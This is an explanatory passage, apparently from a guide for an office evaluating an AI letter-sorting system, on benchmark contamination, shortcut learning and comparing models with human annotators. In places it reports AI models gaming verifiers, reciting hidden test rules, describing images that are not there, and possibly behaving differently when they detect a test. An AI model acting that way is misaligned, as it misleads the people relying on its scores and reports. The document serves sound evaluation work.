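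OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an OpenAI model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working fixes. For example, one set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug report never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the bug report.

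The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. Even so, a model that worked only from the bug reports could hardly score much above 84%.

The second fault had the opposite effect. The bugs and their fixes are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of them, in one case including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the bug report didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the option and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

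The two faults make each other worse. A narrow test is nearly impossible to pass for a model that has only the bug report, but easy for one that has memorised the original fix. A rising score may therefore show only that newer models were trained on more of the answers.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the new test's problems were broken. The audit also found errors that help the model. Human reviewers judged that in 9.4% of all the problems, the main fault was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model scoring 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

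### Finding leaked questions

Suppose a model could answer 70% of the questions on a test without having seen them before, but has memorised the answers to 30% of them. Its score will be about 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 79%. To correct the score, the office would need to know which questions the model had seen and how much seeing them had helped.

The most direct check for leaked questions is to search the training data for text that overlaps with the test. This misses paraphrases and translations, and it requires access to the training data, which few suppliers allow. An outsider can search the web instead, but finding a question online doesn't prove that a particular model trained on it.

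Another approach is to let a model keep writing after it has answered a test question. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this with four base models (language models before their developers train them to follow instructions), giving each a few solved examples and one test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often went on to write out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, although none of them had been in its input. In this way it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. In one HumanEval problem it repeated the original's misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

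The researchers then rescored the models, counting every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, moving it from first to last among the four. This correction is harsh, because the model could probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them.

The method can also give false positives. WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word. A model shown one sentence can guess the other without having seen the test, and all four models reproduced 13–14% of it. The method can miss memorised questions too, so finding none does not prove that a model never saw the test.

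### Testing for a memorised order

A statistical method can detect leaks even when the model never recites a question. The order of the questions in most tests is arbitrary, so *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) compares the probability a model assigns to the questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in shuffled orders. If the model has never seen the test, the published order is no more likely than any other to rank highest, so with 99 shuffled orders it has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so.

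The paper reports that this method can detect a 1,000-question test that appeared only a few times in the training data. It found little sign of widespread contamination in four public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the method to small open models and flagged several multilingual tests, even at a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

The method misses a model that learned the questions in a different order or in reworded form. It also needs the probabilities that the model gives to text, which many commercial services don't reveal. If the test's builders sorted the questions by topic, a model may give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, and the method could flag it even if it was never trained on the questions. The method can't show how much the leak raised the score.

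### New and rewritten questions

Questions written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a newly written test designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new questions, which suggested that their GSM8K scores partly reflected familiarity with the test. The leading models of the time scored about as well on both tests. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still useful.

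A model may also score lower on new questions because they are harder. The best way to tell this from a leak is to test several models. If they all do worse but keep their order, as on the image tests that Recht and colleagues rebuilt, the new questions are probably harder. If one model drops 15 points and similar models drop two, a leak is more likely. New questions also go out of date quickly, because the next model may train on them. And a "new" question may be an old one that its writer found online.

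Rewriting existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. Qin and colleagues tested two models on 89 coding problems and on versions with small changes to the requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the changed versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models may have relied on familiarity with the originals or on some other shortcut, but the similar drops could also mean that the changed problems were harder.

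Rewriting can also fail to reveal a leak, because a model can keep its score on rewritten questions even when part of that score comes from the leak. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) describes an experiment in which each task had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an invented fact that a model couldn't work out. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the facts for half the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest, so that every task could be tested on a version trained on its fact and on one that wasn't. Training on the fact raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 when their structure changed. The size of the gain varied with the model and the task, so it can't be used to correct other models' scores.

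Sometimes the rewritten questions never reach the model. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) examined software that makes small changes to the format of test questions. On two multiple-choice tests, none of the changes appeared in the prompts that the scoring program built. Every model would have seemed unaffected by the changes, because it was answering the original questions. Anyone testing models this way should read a few of the final prompts first.

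### Private tests and details a model shouldn't know

A private test avoids most leaks because its questions never appear in public, but outsiders can't check its answer key or its grading. CritPt's official answers are secret, so Ansari and colleagues had physicists solve 56 of its 70 problems. Before the researchers repaired any questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on those 56 when graded against the physicists' answers. Its published score on all 70 was 32.3%. The researchers attribute most of the gap to differences in grading.

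Questions can also leak while the test is running. Terminal-Bench, a public test for agents that carry out tasks on a computer, now gives a score of zero to any attempt in which the agent found the solution on the internet. A private test can leak if the supplier of the system being tested keeps the questions sent to its service and later trains on them.

Some leaks show up in the answers, when a model knows something that the question doesn't contain. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, although the task never mentions them. While solving 63 tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules on nine of them, compared with one for the previous model. (An LLM judge did the counting.)

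A score can also be suspiciously high if the answer key contains errors. According to *Jais 3*, wrong keys limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, a test of general knowledge, to about 96%. A model that scored 99% on the original version would be giving some of the same wrong answers as the key, most likely because it had seen them.

### What to do with a surprising score

The office can check a surprising score in the following order, with the cheapest steps first.

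1. Find out exactly what the score measures: the version of the test, the number of questions, the grading method, whether the model had tools, and how many attempts it got. On HLE's physics questions, GPT-5.6-Sol originally scored 47.3% on average but 55.9% if one success in four attempts was enough. The office's model would get one attempt per letter.
2. Read 30 of the answers marked wrong, alongside the key. Grading faults like those in PHYBench are obvious within minutes. If there are many, fix the grading and score all the answers again before doing anything else.
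3. Have someone who knows the subject check random samples of the answers marked right and the answers marked wrong, without seeing the marks. Suppose a model got 700 of 1,000 letters right according to the key. The reviewer reads 100 from each group and finds that 4 of the "right" answers are wrong and 40 of the "wrong" ones are right. The corrected score is 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 79%. Checking only the failures would have given 82%.
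4. If the score is still surprisingly high, look for leaks. Ask the supplier when training ended and how it searched for the test questions in its data. Then try new questions on this model and on several others, and look for one that drops much more than the rest.
5. Correct or remove the faulty questions for every model, including the questions a model passed, and report the old and new scores together with the number of questions removed.
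6. Test the model on recent letters that have never left the office, with labels that two caseworkers have checked against the full file. The contract should forbid the supplier from keeping the letters or training on them.

If the office has time for only one of these steps, it should choose the last, because even a flawless physics or coding test is weak evidence of how well a system handles eviction letters.

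## Testing whether right answers come from the intended skill

A model can do well on recent letters that have never left the office, with labels that two caseworkers have checked, and still not be responding to what makes a letter urgent. It may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not what the task is about. Such a model makes errors once the shortcut stops predicting the label.

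### How a shortcut gets into a model

Suppose the office's model works from images of the scanned pages. One branch serves the poorest part of the city, and its scanner leaves a faint grey line down the margin. Of the 20,000 training letters, 2,000 are urgent, and 1,600 of those have the line. Only 900 of the other 18,000 have it. A model that flagged every letter with the line, without using any of the text, would have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. Its Youden's J would be 0.75, higher than the 0.7 of the supplier's model, which uses the text.

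Training strengthens any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to urgency. Relying on such a feature can also keep the model from learning better ones. At first the model might give every letter a 0.1 probability of being urgent. Its prediction for each urgent letter is then 0.9 too low, and training raises the weights of that letter's words in proportion to the error. Once the model has learned that 64% of letters with the line are urgent, its prediction for an urgent letter with the line is only 0.36 too low, so the correction to its words' weights is less than half as large. The line is also easier to learn because its wording never changes, while people describe an eviction in hundreds of ways.

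The line appears in the same proportions in a test drawn from the same letters, so a model that uses it as a shortcut still scores well. If the office then moves all its scanning to one new machine, the line disappears and the model flags nothing.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. They add that psychologists, teachers and linguists know of similar problems, so shortcuts may be common to all learners, including animals and people.

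### Clever Hans and later cases

The most famous example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. He could answer strangers as well as his owner, which seemed to rule out a trick. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions they didn't know the answers to, and in other trials stopped him from seeing the questioner. Hans failed both tests. Pfungst reported in 1907 that the horse had been responding to small movements people unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. Testing Hans with strangers hadn't exposed this because they made the same movements.

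Chest X-rays provide a modern equivalent. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested it on new X-rays from both and on others from Indiana. The scores measure how well the network ranked patients with pneumonia above those without it (guessing gives 0.5).

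| Test X-rays | Score |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the combined test than within either institution. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would give an AUC of 0.861. A second network correctly identified an X-ray's institution more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner, but removing it wouldn't have hidden the source, since most regions of an NIH image were enough to identify it.

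To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients with different rates. When 5% of patients at each institution had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the combined test but only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

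Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several research groups trained models on Covid X-rays from one source and non-Covid X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset from 408 Covid images found in publications and on websites and 112,120 non-Covid images from NIH. A network trained on this dataset did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

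Shortcuts also occur in text. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examines SNLI and MultiNLI, two datasets of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Online workers wrote the second sentences, and many used the same tricks to save time. To contradict a sentence, for example, they often added "nobody" or described someone as sleeping. A simple program that saw only the second sentence got 67% of SNLI and 52–54% of MultiNLI right. Always giving the most common answer would get 34% and 35%, respectively.

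The researchers then tested three full models separately on the pairs this program had got right and the pairs it had got wrong. The best model scored 93.4% on the first group of SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the giveaways. But a model using only the same giveaways would have failed nearly all of the second group, so the 72.7% shows that this model was also comparing the sentences.

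*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar giveaways when a language model wrote the sentences, so an office that uses synthetic letters should check those letters for giveaways too.

### Withhold the part that should matter

The office can blank out the writing on its test letters and leave the margins unchanged. A model that relies on the words should then do no better than guessing, with a J of about 0, while one that relies on the grey line would keep its J of 0.75.

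Vision-language models, which take both images and text, often do surprisingly well when researchers remove the images. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on six sets of questions, including MicroVQA, which uses microscope images. *PathoJev* (October 2026) reports the same check on two sizes of a model for examining tissue samples.

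| Questions | Model | With images | Without images | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | Gu and colleagues |
| JAMA | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | Gu and colleagues |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | Asadi and colleagues |
| PathVQA | PathoJev, 9 billion weights | 94.6% | 62.1% | *PathoJev* |
| PathVQA | PathoJev, 27 billion weights | 95.1% | 86.2% | *PathoJev* |

Asadi and colleagues report that models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average when the images were removed. These figures overstate the problem, because some of the right answers are lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. But each question has five options, so guessing alone would give 20%. Subtracting 20 points from both scores leaves 41.5 and 23.8, which means the model kept 57% of its accuracy above chance.

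The result also depends on how the tester removes the image. GPT-5.1 usually scored lower when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. When they left the image out without comment, the models they tested confidently described one anyway more than 60% of the time on average. The office should therefore blank out its letters without telling the model. It should also check what the model does with a page that failed to scan.

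A model may score well without images because patterns in the questions give away the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that models did better than chance on Polish medical exams when given only the answer options. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends that test builders look for such patterns before releasing a test, by training a model on the text of some questions and testing it on the rest. Testing current models without the images can miss patterns they haven't learned yet.

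Some visual tests are hard to answer correctly without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), models got 40–69% of the basic questions right with the image and only 5–9% without it.

Deleting every question that a model can answer without the image is a crude remedy. Asadi and colleagues did this using three models, and about a quarter of the questions in each of three tests remained. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so the method would discard about half of even a perfect test. It also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because models usually fail them.

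Withholding information from a model can't show whether it uses the right part of what remains. If the office blanked out the whole page, a model that relied on the grey line would fail just like one that reads the words. A model that succeeds without an image may still use the image when it has one, since even a doctor can sometimes guess a diagnosis from the patient's history.

### Change what should not matter

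The office could digitally add the grey line to 200 letters that lack it and remove it from 200 that have it. If the model's verdicts change, the line is influencing them. Any edit might disturb the model, so the office should also add a similar line elsewhere on the page as a control.

DeGrave and colleagues used a control of this kind. They swapped the left-or-right markers between a Covid X-ray and a non-Covid one. The marker from the Covid image raised the network's estimated probability that the other patient had Covid, and the marker from the non-Covid image lowered the estimate for the Covid patient. They then swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most about four had as large an effect.

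A common version of this test for language models is to shuffle the answer options. Gu and colleagues did this on 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Without images, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, or ten questions. With images, it rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, or eight questions, a rise the researchers say may be due to chance. These changes are weak evidence that the model uses a shortcut, especially when it has the images.

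*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports clearer signs from logic puzzles, in a study that included the GPT-5 family. It found systematic shortcuts by checking whether results stayed the same after changes that shouldn't matter. This check can't show how a shortcut works inside the model. It also covers only the features somebody thought to change, so moving the grey line won't expose a model that relies on paper size.

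### Make a small change that should reverse the answer

A model may ignore irrelevant changes because it ignores most of the letter. The office should therefore also make small edits that ought to reverse the verdict, such as changing "the eviction is on Friday" to "the eviction on Friday is cancelled". A caseworker should confirm the new label, since the rest of the letter may still be urgent. The office can then pair each original letter with its edited version and count the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. A model that flags every letter would score zero on this measure, even though it would be right about half the letters.

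Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct, leaving the text unchanged. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder.

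The same figures show that GPT-5 was using the images. If it had ignored them and repeated its earlier answers, it could have scored at most 17% on the new version. It must have got both versions right on between 35% and 52% of the questions. The office needs the exact share, because two separate scores don't show how often the model changed its answer when it should have.

### Test on data from another source

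Testing on letters from a branch that supplied no training data can expose a shortcut nobody has thought of. If the new branch's scanner leaves no line, the model will miss urgent letters from that branch, and the office will see the errors even if nobody there had noticed the line.

A drop in performance doesn't show what caused it, though. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions*, studied a Covid X-ray model that scored 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set ran to January 2022, almost a year longer than the first. The model may have relied on a shortcut, but the patients, the disease or the equipment may also have changed. If the office sees such a drop, it can have caseworkers judge some of the new letters to see whether people find them harder too.

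A model can also pass a test on data from a new source because the same shortcut works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that the positions of patients differed between Covid and non-Covid X-rays in both of their datasets, so part of the network's remaining performance in Spain may not have come from signs of disease. Zech and colleagues describe a shortcut that could work at almost any hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube. It would then miss a collapsed lung in a patient who hasn't been treated yet.

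The office would have the same problem if every branch stamped letters "priority" after a caseworker had read them, and only then scanned them for the archive. A model trained on the archive could learn to rely on the stamp and pass a test at any branch. It would fail on new letters, which haven't been stamped.

Careful data collection can prevent some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs trained to detect specific differences between Covid and non-Covid images. The programs found differences in sharpness and contrast in one popular public dataset, but not in three that medical professionals had assembled.

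### Inspect what the model uses

If the model is a logistic regression like DWP's, someone can read its list of words and weights and look for anything odd. Neural networks need less direct methods, such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. For DeGrave and colleagues' network, the maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers and the edges of the image. A saliency map shows where the influential pixels are but not what the network has detected there, so the researchers confirmed their suspicions by swapping the markers.

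Researchers have also tried to detect from a vision-language model's internal activity whether it used an image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image. It labels the answer as suspect if the two are very similar, then trains small classifiers, called probes, to predict this label from the model's internal activity. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) lists the probes' accuracies as 57–75% for simple linear probes and 71–98% for the best type.

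Even a score of 98% would not mean that the probe detects whether the model used the image, because the label is only a proxy. A model can use an image and still give the answer it would have guessed without it. The model's written explanation isn't reliable evidence either, since Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of real images and of missing ones. The office can use a suspicious map or probe result to decide what to alter next, but it shouldn't accept a reassuring one as proof.

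### What failures on altered questions prove

When a model fails on altered questions, some researchers conclude that it was only matching patterns from its training data. Others blame the test, or point out that people make similar mistakes. An exchange in the summer of 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell who is right.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested language models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Five disks take at least 31 moves, and eight take at least 255. In another puzzle, River Crossing, several pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

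Every model's accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the researchers supplied the method in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. The researchers suggested that large River Crossing puzzles may be rarer on the web, and concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills.

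Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied with three main objections:

- River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the researchers had counted these puzzles as failures.
- Models sometimes stopped early to keep their answers short. Long answers also leave room for slips. A model that gets each token (a small piece of text) right 99.99% of the time would complete 10,000 tokens without a mistake only 37% of the time. A person writing out hundreds of moves would probably slip too.
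- When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, the models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The first objection settles the matter for the impossible puzzles, but it doesn't explain the failure with three pairs. The third objection is weaker, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model could have memorised the program. By Lawsen's own calculation, a full answer for 12 disks would have fitted within the models' limits, yet most models failed before reaching nine disks.

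*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time so that length was no obstacle. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The Apple researchers were therefore partly right about the Tower of Hanoi, and Lawsen was right that impossible puzzles had distorted the River Crossing results.

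An earlier dispute concerned analogy problems based on the alphabet. Critics had scrambled the alphabet to make the problems less familiar. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied with evidence that language models could solve the scrambled versions too.

Current models are much stronger than the ones in these disputes, so the sizes at which the older models failed don't show what current ones can do. But altered questions can still lower scores, as Qin and colleagues' changed coding problems did for two recent models. Before the office treats a failure on edited letters as evidence of a shortcut, it should check that the letters make sense and that caseworkers can judge them correctly.

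### Why equal scores can hide different behaviour

A model that reads the words and a model that detects the grey line could both have a J of 0.75 on the office's test but behave very differently at a new branch. The two PathoJev models are a real example. They scored within a point of each other on PathVQA with images, but without images the larger one scored 24 points higher.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can happen even when developers train models in the same way on the same data. Training starts from random weights, and different starting points can lead to models that perform differently on other kinds of data but score equally well on the usual test, so developers can't use that test to choose between them.

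A larger test helps, but no finite test can rule out every shortcut. If a letter has just 20 yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and 1,000 test letters cover at most 0.1% of them. Many rules would give the same verdicts on those 1,000 letters but different verdicts on others. Each of the checks above eliminates some of these rules, so the office should first check for the shortcuts that are most likely in its own post and would do the most harm. It should also repeat the checks whenever the supplier retrains the model, even if the new version gets the same score.

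A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Asadi and colleagues found that mentioning a dataset's name raised models' scores significantly, which suggests the models had learned patterns specific to that dataset. A language model might also treat an obviously invented letter differently from real post. The office can reduce this risk by using real letters, removing anything that identifies them as a test and mixing them into the daily post.

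## Comparing the system with human judges

Even a model that has passed every check so far will make mistakes, and so will the caseworkers. The office has to compare the two on the same letters before the model takes over any of the reading. Many studies report a single figure, such as 80% agreement with the majority of annotators, but there is no accepted standard for how high it must be. A more useful benchmark is how well each caseworker agrees with the others.

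### Leaving out one caseworker at a time

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn that yardstick into a yes-or-no test. For the office's letters it would work like this:

1. At least three caseworkers label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen letters, and so does the model.
2. Leave out one caseworker, Ann. For each letter, find the share of the other caseworkers who gave the same label as Ann, and the share who gave the same label as the model.
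3. Let M be the share of letters on which the model's figure is at least as high as Ann's, and H the share on which Ann's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count towards both.
4. Choose a margin, ε, to allow for the money and time the model saves. The model beats Ann if M is significantly greater than H − ε.
5. Repeat this for every other caseworker. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

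For step 4, give each letter a score of 1 if Ann did better, −1 if the model did better and 0 for a tie. The average score is H − M, and the test statistic is:

t = (H − M − ε) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of letters. With 100 letters, a t below −1.66 is significant at the 5% level. Repeating the test for several caseworkers gives the model more chances to win by luck, so the paper applies a correction. With three caseworkers, the correction lowers the 5% limit to between 0.9% and 2.7%.

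Suppose the office uses 100 letters and a margin of 0.1. The model does at least as well as Ann on 93 letters, and Ann does at least as well as the model on 90. The model is therefore better on 10 letters, Ann is better on 7, and they tie on 83. This makes s 0.413, and

t = (0.90 − 0.93 − 0.1) / (0.413 / 10) = −3.15

The test shows that the model is not much worse than Ann, not that it is better. The model passes even under the stricter limit, but mostly because of the margin. With a margin of zero, t would be −0.73, which could easily be luck.

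### How a model that never flags anything can pass

The test requires three or more people, but the earlier table of two caseworkers is enough to show a serious weakness. Each marked 10 of 100 letters urgent, and only 4 letters were on both lists. The weakness appears when we add a model that labels every letter "not urgent".

If we leave out the first caseworker and use the second's labels as the standard, the first caseworker does better than the model on the 4 letters that both caseworkers marked urgent. The model does better on the 6 that only the first marked urgent, and it ties with the first caseworker on the other 90. H is 0.94, M is 0.96 and t is −3.8. Leaving out the second caseworker instead gives the same result, so the model passes the test even though it would never help anyone.

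Something similar happened with real data. In one dataset, experts scored summaries from 1 to 5 for consistency with the original article, and 89% got a 5. Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave mostly 5s, passed the test on consistency and did far better than the other models, even though its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the experts' across the whole dataset.

Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to letters with rare labels, taking each letter's label from the majority of the remaining caseworkers. In the example, the 10 urgent letters get a weight of 10 each and the 90 others get 1.11 each, so each group counts for half. The weighted H is 0.97 and the weighted M is 0.80. The model now falls short by more than the margin, so t is positive and the model fails. But ten letters now carry half the weight, so the 100 letters give only about as much precision as 36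 equally weighted ones. The office would need several hundred letters for a reliable answer.

### Results, and how much depends on the margin

Calderon and colleagues tried the test with six models from 2024 on ten datasets, which ranged from restaurant reviews to photographs of skin lesions. On eight datasets, at least one model passed with instructions alone. On a ninth, two models passed once the prompt included four labelled examples. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two chatbot answers. Current models are much stronger, so these results are a poor guide to which tasks a machine can do now.

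Success also varied within a single task. Every model tested on the skin lesions passed on questions about colour, but the models did poorly on questions about shape. The office should therefore test the system separately on housing, benefits and other letters if it can get enough labels.

The choice of margin can decide whether a model passes. The paper suggests 0.2 when the model would replace experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. When the researchers varied the margin for four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset at margins above 0.3, and nearly all failed at margins below 0.05. The suggested margin is largest for experts because they cost the most to hire, yet organisations often hire experts because mistakes would have serious consequences. The paper does allow researchers to take those consequences into account.

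A margin of 0.1 means the office would accept a model even if the letters it handles worse than a caseworker outnumber those it handles better by almost 10,000 a year. Whoever sets the margin should work out such a figure and choose the margin before seeing the results.

The ordinary test also favours a model that reproduces any habit the caseworkers share. A model passes most easily by always giving the majority's label, even if the majority read only the first page. Calderon and colleagues describe a version for a single trusted expert, which compares how well the model and each caseworker match the expert's labels. The office should use this version, and the housing adviser with the full file could be the expert.

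### Why poor human labels flatter a machine

Suppose the model is right on 10 fewer letters in every 100 than the people it would replace, and that all mistakes are independent and equally likely in either direction.

| People right | Model right | Two people agree | Model and a person agree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 90.5% | 81.5% | 9 points |
| 65% | 55% | 54.5% | 51.5% | 3 points |

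The model is equally far behind in both rows, but against the less accurate people it seems almost as good as they are. The general rule is:

gap in agreement = gap in accuracy × J of the person who supplies the reference label

With one person's labels as the standard, 1,000 letters and a margin of 0.1, the expected t is about −0.75 in the first row and −3.2 in the second, so the model would usually fail against the good caseworkers and pass against the poor ones. With only 100 letters it would probably fail against both, because noisy labels also make the result less certain.

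Calderon and colleagues found both effects in simulations. They ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree, and to use more examples and a smaller margin when agreement is low. A supplier that wants its product to pass has an incentive to do the opposite, so the office should choose the annotators itself.

### Raw agreement and the order of the answers

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the human verdicts 79–85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51, or 34 to 41 points below raw agreement. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively right answers, and 10 on RewardBench.

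Chance agreement explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. The researchers calculated raw agreement without the comparisons that people had called a tie, but included them in kappa. They put chance agreement at about a third, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77, but they measured 0.51. The judges probably did badly on the ties. A buyer who sees "85% agreement" should ask which cases the supplier left out.

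The study also shows why a judge that reliably repeats its verdicts may not be a good one. The researchers ran the same comparisons several times and also swapped the order of the two answers. The table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | Reliability when repeated, MT-Bench | Preference for one position, MT-Bench | Verdicts that changed with the order, MT-Bench | Verdicts that changed with the order, JudgeBench |
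|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.5 points | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.8 points | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.4 points | 3.8% | 2.2% |

The two most repeatable judges also had the strongest preference for one position, measured in points away from an even split. A repeat test alone would have ranked them first despite this bias. The problem is not typical, since none of the other 14 judges in this comparison combined very high reliability with a strong bias. The researchers switched off or limited the models' reasoning where they could, which may have affected the results.

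The office's letters don't come in pairs, but a language model could still favour whichever label the prompt lists first, or judge a letter differently after a run of desperate ones. The office can check for both problems by reversing the order of the labels and shuffling the letters.

Length used to be another common bias. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between an answer's length and the judges' verdicts, though they used only one set of instructions. LLM judges can also be harsher than people. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, asked three LLMs to score essays by people learning English. Human raters put 36.3% of the scores in the top two levels, while no model put more than 4.2% there. The models had a rewritten version of the raters' instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

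### The same average, different letters

Suppose the caseworkers and the model each mark 100 of 1,000 letters urgent, but only 40 letters are on both lists. The totals match even though the model has missed 60 of the 100 letters the caseworkers chose. The model may be good enough for estimating how many urgent letters to expect next month, but the office can't trust it to sort them.

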